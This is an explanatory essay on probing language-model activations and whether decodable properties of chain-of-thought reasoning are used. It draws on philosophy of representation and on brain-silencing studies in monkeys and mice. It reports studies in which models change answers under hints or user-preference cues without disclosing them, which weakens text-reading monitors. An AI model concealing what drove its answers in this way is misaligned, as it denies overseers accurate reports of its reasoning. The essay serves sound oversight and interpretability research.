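# Does decoding a property of a model's reasoning show that the model uses it?

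## Probes, written reasoning and the difference between decodable and used

Probing is a method for finding what information a neural network holds as it runs. Researchers record the network's internal numbers on many examples, label each example for a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or an answer is wrong, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the property from the numbers. The method took shape in the mid-2010s, in work on grammar and image recognition. Researchers now also apply it to the reasoning that large language models write out before they answer. Probes can often predict whether that reasoning is honest, whether it is mistaken, and whether the answer was already decided. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but doesn't establish whether the model uses it.

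### What a probe computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. That vector is an activation, written h. The simplest kind of probe is linear. It has one weight for every number in h, collected in a vector w, plus a constant b, and it computes

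p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The term w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1, so p can represent the probability that the property holds. For a made-up activation of three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5, w·h + b is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, and p is about 0.73.

Training the probe adjusts w and b until p is high on examples that have the property and low on the rest, without changing the model. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) insisted on keeping the probe's training separate from the model, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. When a property belongs to a whole passage, a probe can score every token and average the scores. This is one of the baseline designs in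 *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes meant for Google's deployed models.

A probe with several thousand weights can almost always reproduce the labels of a thousand training examples exactly, even if the labels are random, so its score on those examples means very little. Researchers therefore test the probe on held-out examples, which they don't use to train it. A property is decodable if a probe predicts it from activations better than chance on the held-out examples.

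The usual measure for detectors is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it does not determine how many flags will be false. If one case in a hundred is bad, and a detector flags 90% of the bad cases and 10% of the good ones, only about one flag in twelve is right.

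### Two senses of "faithful"

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so the written steps can affect the answer. But the question also stays in the input, so the model may get its answer directly from the question and write the steps without using them.

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Nobody can compare all of a large model's computation with its text, so researchers test for something narrower, and they have come to use "faithful" in two senses.

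In one sense, a chain of thought is faithful if the answer depends on the written steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by cutting a model's reasoning off after each sentence and asking for the answer. They also planted a mistake in one step and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the text, the model did not need the text to reach it. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

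The other sense is whether the text mentions what drove the answer. To test this, experimenters need to know at least one thing that drove it, so they add an influence to the question themselves, a method Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example. A model that correctly names the Mississippian culture as the temple-mound builders gets the same question again, with the added remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, Hohokam. If the model switches to Hohokam, the remark very probably caused the switch, since models switched for other reasons only about 1% to 5% of the time. A second language model then judges whether the reasoning mentions that the professor's opinion influenced the answer. Repeating the remark does not count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned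 the influence in 59% of such cases, and DeepSeek's non-reasoning counterpart did so in 7%.

The same text can satisfy one sense and fail the other. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) took reasoning that three small models had written under a hint without mentioning it, and placed that reasoning under the original question with the hint removed. The probability of the hinted answer still rose, so the answer depended on steps that carried some of the hint's influence without disclosing it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of this omission is incompleteness, which results from compressing a large parallel computation into a few sentences. Their evidence for that is mixed. With sixteen attempts instead of one, one of their models mentioned the professor's hint at least once in about 90% of cases, but extra attempts barely helped when the hint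 was in the prompt's metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

### Why overseers want probes

The hint experiments are the main reason to doubt that reading a model's chain of thought, which would be the easiest check, is enough to decide whether to trust its output. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Turpin and colleagues found that biased prompts changed models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the design on twelve models with openly available weights and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, which Young attributes to blunter hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but every model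 left out the hint in some of the cases where it had changed the answer.

Newer work places hints where an AI agent would encounter them while working. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models clues about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. When the answer followed the preference, all fifteen models stated the decision to tailor it less often if the clue came from the tool. A recent language model that read the full transcripts, including the reasoning, detected the tailoring with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.73.

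A probe takes its input from the activations instead of the text, so a faithfulness detector built on one might catch what the text omits. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) report that probes trained on hinted questions beat a monitor that read the reasoning. They leave open whether the features those probes rely on have any causal role.

### Three claims about a successful probe

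Suppose a probe separates honest from dishonest chains of thought on held-out examples with an AUROC of 0.95. Someone who reports this could be claiming any of the following:

1. The property is decodable. A probe can predict it from the activations.
2. The model uses the decoded information. Changing that information inside the model, and nothing else, changes the behaviour in question.
3. The model uses it in the role that the probe's label names. What it acts on is dishonesty, and not something that happened to go along with dishonesty in the examples.

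The AUROC is evidence that the property is decodable, but not direct evidence that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to the probing procedure. Researchers train the model on its own task, then train a probe on the model's activations for a different task, and they score the probe without reference to the model's original task. Belinkov notes that early work largely assumed the model used whatever the probe found.

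Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input, a reasoning text or an activation to see what else changes. The professor's remark changes the input, and Lanham and colleagues' cuts change the reasoning text. Neither isolates the information that a probe has decoded, which requires altering that information in the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, therefore recommends probes only for generating hypotheses, which interventions should then confirm. Not every decision needs that confirmation, since picking transcripts for a human to read can rest on weaker evidence than approving a model for release.

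### A perfect probe on an idle unit

A network small enough to check by hand shows that a value can be decodable from a unit the network doesn't use. Its input, z, is either +1 or −1. Its two internal units, h1 and h2, both copy z. The output is h1, and h2 has no outgoing connections.

Now train a probe on h2 alone. Weight 5 and constant 0 will do, giving p = sigmoid(5·h2), which is 0.99 when z is +1 and 0.01 when z is −1. The AUROC is 1, on held-out examples as on any others. Interventions tell a different story:

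| Case, with z = +1 | h1 | h2 | Probe on h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +1 | +1 | 0.99 | +1 |
| Set h2 to −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.01 | +1 |
| Set h1 to −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.99 | −1 |

Setting h2 to −1 reverses the probe's prediction, but no value of h2 changes the output. Setting h1 to −1 does reverse the output, without changing the probe's prediction.

Giving the probe both units does not help. Its score is then w1·h1 + w2·h2, which equals (w1 + w2)·z because both units equal z. Only the sum of the weights affects the score, so (5, 0), (0, 5) and (100, −95) all give the same score on every input the network can receive. More data therefore cannot show which unit drives the output. To find out, we have to set the units to different values, a state the network never produces itself. This off-distribution state is harmless in the toy case because we can see all the wiring. In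 a large model, it may cause behaviour that would not otherwise occur, and that possibility makes almost every intervention on activations harder to interpret.

Real networks can contain many units like h2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access. Information can even become easier to decode as it passes through a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, with its weights still random, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers.

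Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a case similar to the toy network in a working language model. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, to answer True or False to factual statements and to give the wrong answer. They then trained a probe for truth and broke the activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and by how strongly a small change in it affected the model's preference for True over False. The top hundred of each ranking had twelve features in common. Subtracting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Subtracting the same number of features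 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and subtracting random features flipped 1%. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. Unlike h2, the probe-only features had some effect on the output, since 6% is above the random rate, but a large part of what this probe picks up has little to do with what the model answers.

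A model can also use information that probes barely decode, so poor probe accuracy doesn't prove that the model ignores it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in models that count objects in images, probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, but replacing those activations flipped the model's prediction.

Even when a network uses the information a probe decodes, the probe's label may misdescribe that information. Suppose that in the toy network z records whether the prompt is long, and that in the researcher's examples all the dishonest replies and none of the honest ones followed long prompts. A probe on h1 labeled "dishonest" would classify every example correctly, and changing h1 would change the output, but the information decoded and used would be prompt length.

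Tiwari and colleagues' results include a case of this kind. When they subtracted the sixteen features that mattered to both the probe and the model, 86 of 800 answers changed from True to False and only 4 from False to True. If the features had controlled whether the model followed the instruction to deceive, removing them should have moved answers towards the facts, so some would have changed to True and others to False. Accuracy, which was 40% under the instruction to answer wrongly, did not rise. The model was using these features, but they apparently pushed it towards answering "True", so an overseer who treated them as a switch between honesty and deception would have been mistaken.

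## The philosophical argument that decoding does not establish representation

Neuroscientists encountered the gap between decoding and use well before anyone probed a language model's reasoning. Since about 2001 they have trained classifiers on brain scans to predict what a person is looking at, a technique called multivariate pattern analysis. A functional MRI scanner records blood oxygenation in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The readings from one brain region form a vector, and a linear classifier learns a weight for each entry, as a probe does for a model's activation vector. Many researchers concluded that the region represents whatever the classifier predicted.

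In the sense at issue here, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and affects how the system works because of that information. Representation in this sense includes use, so the dispute over brain scans bears directly on what a successful probe shows.

### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the inference the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this "provides strong evidence about what information those patterns represent". They think the dictum is false, but they first reconstruct the case for it:

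1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from neural activity, the activity contains information about those conditions.
2. If the brain stores content in patterns of activity, there must be some way to decode it, because other parts of the brain have to.
3. A state represents what it carries information about, provided that the information is in a format the system can use.
4. A linear classifier works enough like the brain's own decoding to stand in for it.
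5. So if a linear classifier can decode something, the brain probably represents it.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. A single neuron can, roughly, add up its inputs with different weights and respond when the total is high enough, and a linear classifier does the same. If the classifier can extract the information, it seems that a neuron further along could too. Neuroscientists already rejected the inference for nonlinear classifiers, on the grounds that a powerful one can extract information that the brain cannot.

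Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also greedy, because they exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does. The primary visual cortex (V1), for example, contains columns of neurons that respond to edges of different orientations. The columns are about 2 mm across in humans and voxels are usually larger, so the scanner should blur the columns together. Linear classifiers can still decode orientation from V1, and researchers disagree about how. The classifier may rely on small accidents in how voxels sample the columns, on a bias in V1's map of the visual field, or on activity caused by the edges of the test image. The brain does use orientation information in V1, but successful decoding doesn't show that the classifier uses the same information.

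Higher decoding accuracy doesn't establish representation either. In one experiment, classifiers decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but 65% from V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion, so using accuracy to locate motion processing would have identified the wrong area.

Decoding is better evidence when it is linked to behaviour. In a shape-recognition task, classifiers could decode the shape's category from two brain areas, but decoding worked better when the participant answered correctly in only one of them, the lateral occipital cortex. Ritchie and colleagues still don't think this is enough, because a region can carry information that the brain doesn't use but that correlates with information it does use.

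Their proposed solution is to predict the details of behaviour from the geometry of the activity. A linear classifier draws a boundary between two categories, and each pattern of activity lies at some distance from it. According to psychological models of choice, people respond more slowly to items near their own decision boundary. Two studies found that responses were slower when the pattern was closer to the classifier's boundary. For a probe, the distance corresponds to the size of w·h + b, and one could check whether it predicts, for example, how easily the model changes its answer under pressure.

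This makes accidental decoding less likely, but it is still a correlation. If the toy network's input z could take any value between −1 and +1, the idle unit h2 would predict the strength of the output exactly as well as h1, which produces that output. Ritchie and colleagues say that the reaction-time results suggest how to proceed but are not sufficient.

### The experimenter and the cortex as receivers

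A related criticism starts from the concept of information. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a transmitter sends a signal over a channel to a receiver, which decodes it. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) points out that neuroscientists often leave out the receiver. The paper illustrates the receiver's importance with a thermostat. In one design, the heater runs as long as current flows through the wire. In another, each pulse of current toggles the heater between on and off. Someone who measured only the current could not tell what it would make the heater do.

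In a decoding study, the experimenter is the receiver of the brain's signals. To find out what the brain represents, researchers have to treat the rest of the cortex as the receiver, and it may have access to much less. A classifier can combine signals from all of V1, whereas a neuron in V2, the next visual area, takes its input from a small part of V1. An orderly pattern also doesn't have to be useful to the brain. Some people with amblyopia ("lazy eye") have an intact cortical map of the weak eye's visual field. An experimenter could use the map to work out where an object is, yet these people judge positions very poorly with that eye.

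In a language model, the later layers receive an activation. Researchers can record every number in it, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that this gives far more direct access than any scanner. A complete record avoids a scanner's blurring, but it does not show which parts of the activation the later layers act on.

Sometimes the experimenter is the right receiver, as in de-Wit and colleagues' examples of lie detection and checking whether a coma patient is conscious. A faithfulness detector that picks out transcripts for human review is a similar case. It has to be reliable for the reviewer, and it can be reliable even if the model doesn't use the signal.

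### Images in the retina and numbers in binary

A powerful enough decoder could classify images from recordings of the retina, because everything the brain learns from the eyes passes through it. But classifying images is not considered the retina's function. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* to warn that accurate decoding is not evidence of what a brain area is for.

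Using a linear decoder doesn't remove the problem by itself. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain that a linear decoder trained on retinal responses to particular pictures of cats and dogs would probably succeed on new recordings of the same pictures, since each picture produces its own pattern. It should fail on pictures of other cats and dogs, because the retinal patterns for the two categories are too mixed for a linear decoder to separate. A probe for unfaithful reasoning likewise needs to be tested on held-out questions, not just on new samples of reasoning about its training questions.

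In the second example, the system does hold the relevant information, but in a different code. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that decoded the binary codes of numbers from their decimal features. Binary 1101 and decimal 13 are the same number, and fixed rules convert one to the other. For instance, the last binary digit is 1 exactly when the last decimal digit is odd. Decoding therefore works even though the binary code doesn't contain the decimal digits. A probe labeled "the answer is decided" could succeed in the same way if the model computed only the gap between its top two answers.

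Kriegeskorte and Douglas nevertheless take a more favourable view of linear decoding. If a linear decoder generalises to new examples, a downstream neuron that received enough of the pattern could read the information in one step. They call such information "explicit" and count its presence as some evidence for or against theories of what a region does. This middle position is reasonable, because a property that a linear probe can decode on new questions is a better candidate for use than one that only a large nonlinear probe can extract. But linear decoding shows only that a downstream neuron could read the information, not that one does, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas define representation by what downstream regions do with the information.

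They also warn against reading much into a decoder's weights. Suppose one voxel records a signal plus noise, and a second records the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the signal, so the best decoder gives the second voxel a large negative weight, even though that voxel contains no information about the signal. A large weight in a probe may have the same explanation.

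### Four further challenges

In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard raise four more problems. The first two concern representation in a strong sense, where a state has a definite content that explains what the system does. The other two arise even if "represents" only means "reliably varies with".

**Cross-cutting categories.** Suppose a neuroscientist trains a classifier on brain scans to tell whether people are looking at pictures of living or non-living things. A colleague later finds the scans and pictures without the labels, notices that every living thing pictured is small and every non-living thing is large, and trains a classifier for size that succeeds on the same patterns. Adding pictures of large animals and small objects would settle whether the patterns reflect life or size, but some other category might still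 fit the data equally well. Similarly, actual studies of one area on the underside of the brain have found distinct patterns for types of object, for their real-world size, and for whether they are animate. The same problem arises in the toy network, where dishonesty is confounded with prompt length.

**Misrepresentation.** A classifier's error does not show that the brain misrepresented something. Suppose the first classifier labels a cow "non-living". If the pattern stands for size, the brain made no mistake, because the cow is large. A classifier can also be wrong about something that the participant perceived correctly.

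A classifier with two categories learns only what separates them. If cats are aloof and dogs are friendly, it may give a friendly teddy bear a high score for "dog" and a rabbit a score near the middle, even though the rabbit has much more in common with both animals. A score near the middle can mean that an item resembles both categories or neither. Adding a neutral third category helps, but researchers then need to know what puts an item in it. A probe trained on honest and deliberately misleading reasoning has the same problem with reasoning that is merely confused.

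When decoding fails, the cause may be the choice of examples, the type of classifier or the resolution of the measurement. A brain-scan voxel 3 mm on each side contains roughly 630,000 neurons. In macaques, classifiers trained on scans could not identify individual faces from areas where single neurons clearly distinguish them. Resolution is not an issue for language models, but the choice of examples and the type of classifier still are. The object-counting models in the previous section used information that probes had trouble finding.

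Gessell and colleagues don't suggest abandoning decoding, but they expect that good evidence of representation will require interventions, such as stimulating neurons directly, together with better theory. Theory matters because the same neural firing can be interpreted in different ways. On the classic account, for example, certain neurons in V1 signal the orientation of an edge, while on another they signal a mismatch between the brain's prediction and the input from the eye.

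### What representation requires beyond correlation

The decoder's dictum is nearly true by definition on the most permissive theories of representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. If representation were only this, a successful probe would be direct evidence of it.

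The usual objection is that representations can be wrong. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning. Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, but a fuel gauge can indicate petrol when the tank is empty. Thoughts can be wrong in the same way, so a theory of representation has to allow for error. Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a period of learning. If the state later occurs when that thing is absent, it is mistaken. A probe trained on a finished model doesn't reveal that learning history.

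Other theories also require a consumer, a part of the system that acts on the state. Ruth Millikan's is the best known of these, and de-Wit and colleagues' requirement of a receiver in the cortex is similar. Others require a function. For the philosopher Nicholas Shea, internal states represent when they stand in a relation to the world that the system can exploit, and when internal processes use them to perform a task that the system has acquired through natural selection or learning. Training is an obvious candidate for how a language model acquires its tasks, though it is less clear whether tasks it picks up from its prompt count.

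Consumer and function theories both require facts about what happens downstream of the state, but *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that probing relies on how activity correlates with what came before it.

### Harding's criteria, applied to "the answer is already decided"

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these requirements into tests for language models. Activations at some point in a model represent a property, for a given task, if they meet three criteria:

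- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

To test the claim that an activation represents that the answer is already decided, we need a definition of "decided" and a task. We can call the answer decided at a given token if the model would give the same answer whether it stopped there or reasoned for another thousand tokens. The task can be to stop reasoning at the right time. It can't be to give the answer, because having an answer is different from representing that one has settled on it. For example, a person can settle on a restaurant without thinking "I have settled".

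**Information.** Harding measures information with a standard formula:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Z is the property and h is the activation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activation, in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty remaining afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(Z | h) directly, but it is never larger than a probe's expected prediction loss (its cross-entropy). If the answer is decided in half of the examples, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's average held-out loss is then 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least about 0.7 bits of information about Z. The claim could pass this test easily, because it would pass even if the probe only registered how far the reasoning had got, provided that the model usually settles on an answer late.

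The test for use is an intervention on the activation that makes every plausible probe for "decided" less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. A plausible probe is one that could resemble the way later layers read the activation, such as a small linear one. As in the decoder's dictum, the probe stands in for the system's own readout, but here it only checks what the intervention removed. The model's behaviour then shows whether the model was using it.

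The model's performance must also get worse in the way one would expect. In Harding's example, a model has to continue "the man with the children" and puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If removing the information about singular and plural leads to 50% on each, the model was using it. If the model moves to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its performance may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

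Intervening on "decided" should make the model stop reasoning at the wrong time. It should either keep checking an answer it has already settled on or stop when more reasoning would have changed the answer. If it is made to answer immediately, it should give the same answer as it would have without the intervention. A switch from B to C would suggest that the intervention had damaged the answer itself and so had not isolated the right information.

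To test for misrepresentation, researchers look for cases in which the model stopped too early and the probes wrongly classified the answer as decided. They then move the activation until the probes correctly classify it as "undecided", again without disturbing other properties. If the model now continues reasoning, the original activation misrepresented the situation. If it still stops, the error may have been only in the probes. This test partly answers Gessell and colleagues' point that a classifier's errors can differ from the system's.

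Harding presents these tests as an ideal that real experiments approximate. Nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. A backup mechanism in later layers may hide an intervention's effect, and the intervention may push the activation off-distribution. Some properties may also be too closely correlated to separate, as "decided" and "confident" could well be. Harding accepts that in such cases there may be no fact about which one the model represents.

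### Is the use criterion too strict or too loose?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that Harding ties representation too closely to a single task. A map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city, and we would not say that it represents the streets for only one trip. Similarly, a model might have the information that its answer is decided, and use it to choose between firm and hesitant wording but not to choose when to stop. The model would fail the test above even though it uses the information. Yetman asks instead whether the state has a causal role in behaviour related to the property in general, and whether that behaviour persists when circumstances change slightly.

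Yetman also considers the misrepresentation criterion too strong, because errors in a representation may not cause failures, and correcting them may not improve anything. For example, a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways.

Yetman also takes up the opposite complaint, from the philosopher William Ramsey, that machine-learning researchers tend to call anything on the causal path from input to output a representation, which empties the word of meaning. Causal influence alone is not enough for representation. A map used to soak up spilled milk affects the kitchen floor, but not because of what is printed on it. Harding's requirement that performance worsen in an expected way excludes such cases, but it depends on how precisely researchers state what they expect. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on Gemma, for example, would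 have confirmed a prediction that some answers would change, but not a prediction that they would move towards the facts.

The objection about vague expectations is the most serious of these for an overseer, who can address it by writing down the predicted change before intervening. The objection about single tasks matters less in oversight, because an overseer usually wants to know about one behaviour, such as whether the model stops checking its work once it has settled on an answer. A positive result for that behaviour gives the overseer what they need, even if a philosopher would want more evidence before calling it representation. A negative result also applies only to that behaviour, since the model may use the same information for something else.

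## What happened when decodable brain signals were silenced

In the shape-recognition study from the previous section (Williams, Dang and Kanwisher, 2007), decoding from the lateral occipital cortex was better when participants answered correctly. The pattern in the early visual cortex was no weaker when they answered wrongly, so its presence was evidently not enough for a correct answer.

However, the researchers didn't choose which trials would go wrong. If a participant's attention lapsed, the lateral occipital pattern and the answer could both suffer, even if the answer did not depend on the pattern. A similar study, *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* (2008), found that shapes that looked alike to participants produced similar patterns in the posterior fusiform part of the region, but not in the part where Williams and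 colleagues had linked patterns to correct answers. To find out whether behaviour depends on a pattern, researchers have to change the brain activity themselves, and most of the direct evidence comes from animals.

### Silencing two areas that predict a monkey's choice

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared two areas of the monkey brain. The middle temporal area (MT) responds to visual motion. Firing in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) rises or falls as evidence for one choice accumulates, so many neuroscientists thought that LIP helped make the decision.

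Two macaques watched a patch of small striped elements for about a second. Some of the elements drifted in one direction or its opposite, and the monkey reported the overall direction by looking at one of two targets. The researchers first calculated each neuron's choice probability, which is the AUROC for predicting the monkey's choice from that neuron's firing. They used exact repeats of stimuli with no motion on average, so a neuron could not score well just by responding to differences in the picture. The mean was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

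They then infused muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, into one area at a time. Electrodes a millimetre away confirmed that the neurons had gone quiet, and the researchers estimated that the silence extended at least 2.5 mm in every direction. To measure the effect on behaviour, they fitted a curve to the monkey's choices:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

P is the probability of choosing one particular target, and x is the strength of motion towards that target, which is negative for motion in the opposite direction. The slope β measures sensitivity, or how sharply the choices change with the motion. The midpoint α measures bias towards one side.

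Silencing MT reduced sensitivity by 68.5% over six sessions. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover, so the monkeys weren't merely drowsy. LIP predicted the monkeys' choices much better than MT did, but silencing it reduced sensitivity by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change, and caused no detectable bias. The monkeys apparently did not need LIP to make the choice.

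A separate task showed that the drug did work in LIP. The monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward, and silencing LIP on one side of the brain made them choose the target on the opposite side about 9% less often. Their eye movements to that side also became less accurate. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision signals "do not appear to be critical" for judging the motion, and suggested that the signals might be feedback from other areas or a product of long training.

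Experiments in rodents gave similar results. Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, silenced a parietal area in rats that also tracks accumulating evidence. Katz and colleagues cite this work as another case in which decisions survived. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, studied mice that steered a wheel to report what they saw. They found movement-related activity across the whole upper surface of the cortex, but silencing biased the mice's choices only when it targeted visual or frontal areas.

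These results count against even the version of the decoder's dictum that requires a decoded signal to predict behaviour. A signal can predict what an animal is about to do, with the stimulus held constant, even when silencing that signal makes little measurable difference to what the animal does. For the same reason, a probe that predicts a model's next answer from its activations has not necessarily found what produces the answer.

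### An effect that wore off

A brain that loses one area may start to rely on others. Katz and colleagues looked for such compensation by tracking accuracy and bias within and across sessions, and found no sign that an early impairment had worn off. In six further sessions, they placed both targets on the same side of space to limit any help from the other hemisphere, and still saw no clear change. But they accepted that other areas might do the same work in parallel.

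In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) did find an effect that wore off. They mapped how far the relevant neurons extended in each of four monkeys, then silenced tissue in one hemisphere, about one and a half times as much as the earlier studies had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two flashes came first.

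In the first hundred trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. In sessions with a clear early bias, they got only about 60% of trials right when the correct target was on that side, compared with 80% to 100% when it was on the other. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from session to session. Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout, so the bias did not fade because they had recovered. In a simple test at the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side, so they had learned to do the task without LIP but had not recovered in general.

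The source of the compensation is unknown, but it may be activity elsewhere in the brain. The review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes a scanning experiment in which monkeys with LIP silenced on one side sometimes still chose targets on the affected side. When they did, several frontal, parietal and temporal areas in both hemispheres were more active than usual.

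Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies silenced only a fraction of the relevant neurons, which would weaken the effect and let the brain compensate faster. They also suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in Katz and colleagues' display gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time. Both explanations are plausible, but no one has tested either directly against Katz and colleagues' null result.

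The two studies also disagree less than it first appears. In the later study, silencing LIP consistently biased the monkeys' choices, but its effect on sensitivity varied between animals. The bias is weak evidence that the monkeys were using the motion information in LIP, because Katz and colleagues also produced a bias in a task with no motion to judge. However, sensitivity might not fall much when only one side is silenced, since the LIP on the other side carries evidence for both choices.

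LIP's role may also depend on the task. According to *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* (2025), a later silencing study found that LIP does contribute to flexible visual decisions, more to evaluating the stimulus than to selecting the movement. A null result in one task therefore doesn't show that an area is unused in others, as Yetman's example of the Toronto map also implies.

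An experiment in mice shows more simply that a null result can hide a contribution. Morandell and Huber (2017), in *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, trained mice to push or pull a joystick shortly after a touch to the paw. Silencing either of two motor areas alone during the delay did not affect the choice, but silencing both did. Testing the areas only one at a time would have led to the wrong conclusion that neither contributed.

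The brain does not always compensate for silencing, however. In Katz and colleagues' experiments, the impairment from silencing MT lasted throughout each session. But Fetsch, Odean and colleagues suppressed small parts of MT with light and found a brief effect (*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, 2018), which Jeurissen and colleagues interpret as compensation within a single trial. How much a null result means depends on how much the researchers silenced, how soon they measured the behaviour, and what else could have done the same job.

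### How an area can predict a choice with little influence on it

An area can predict a choice because its activity is correlated with activity that the brain does use. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, worked out the consequences mathematically. In their model, the brain estimates something about the world by adding up the firing of many neurons, each multiplied by a readout weight. A neuron with a weight of zero has no influence on the estimate. The correlation between neuron k and the estimate, on repeats of the same stimulus, is

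C_k = Σ_j w_j Cov(r_k, r_j) / (σ_k σ_est)

Here r_j is the firing of neuron j, w_j is its weight, and σ_k and σ_est are the standard deviations of neuron k and of the estimate. The sum runs over all neurons. Setting w_k to zero removes only neuron k's own term, so C_k can still be high if neuron k varies together with neurons that have large weights.

An unused neuron can even predict the choice better than any neuron the brain uses. Suppose the estimate is the sum of four independent neurons, each with a variance of 1. The sum has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so each neuron's correlation with it is 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5. Now add a fifth neuron with a weight of zero, so that silencing it would not change the estimate. Its activity equals the sum of the other four plus independent noise with a variance of 4. Its covariance with the estimate is 4 and its standard deviation is √8,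 so its correlation is 4/(√8 × 2), or about 0.71.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues applied the model to data from monkeys that judged whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. Neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) predicted the monkeys' choices better than neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd). But silencing MSTd made the monkeys' judgements worse, and silencing VIP did not. This suggests that the brain hardly uses VIP for this task. The model can reproduce the data on that assumption, using a readout that weights MSTd about fourteen times as heavily as VIP. In that case, VIP predicts choices mainly because it shares noise with MSTd.

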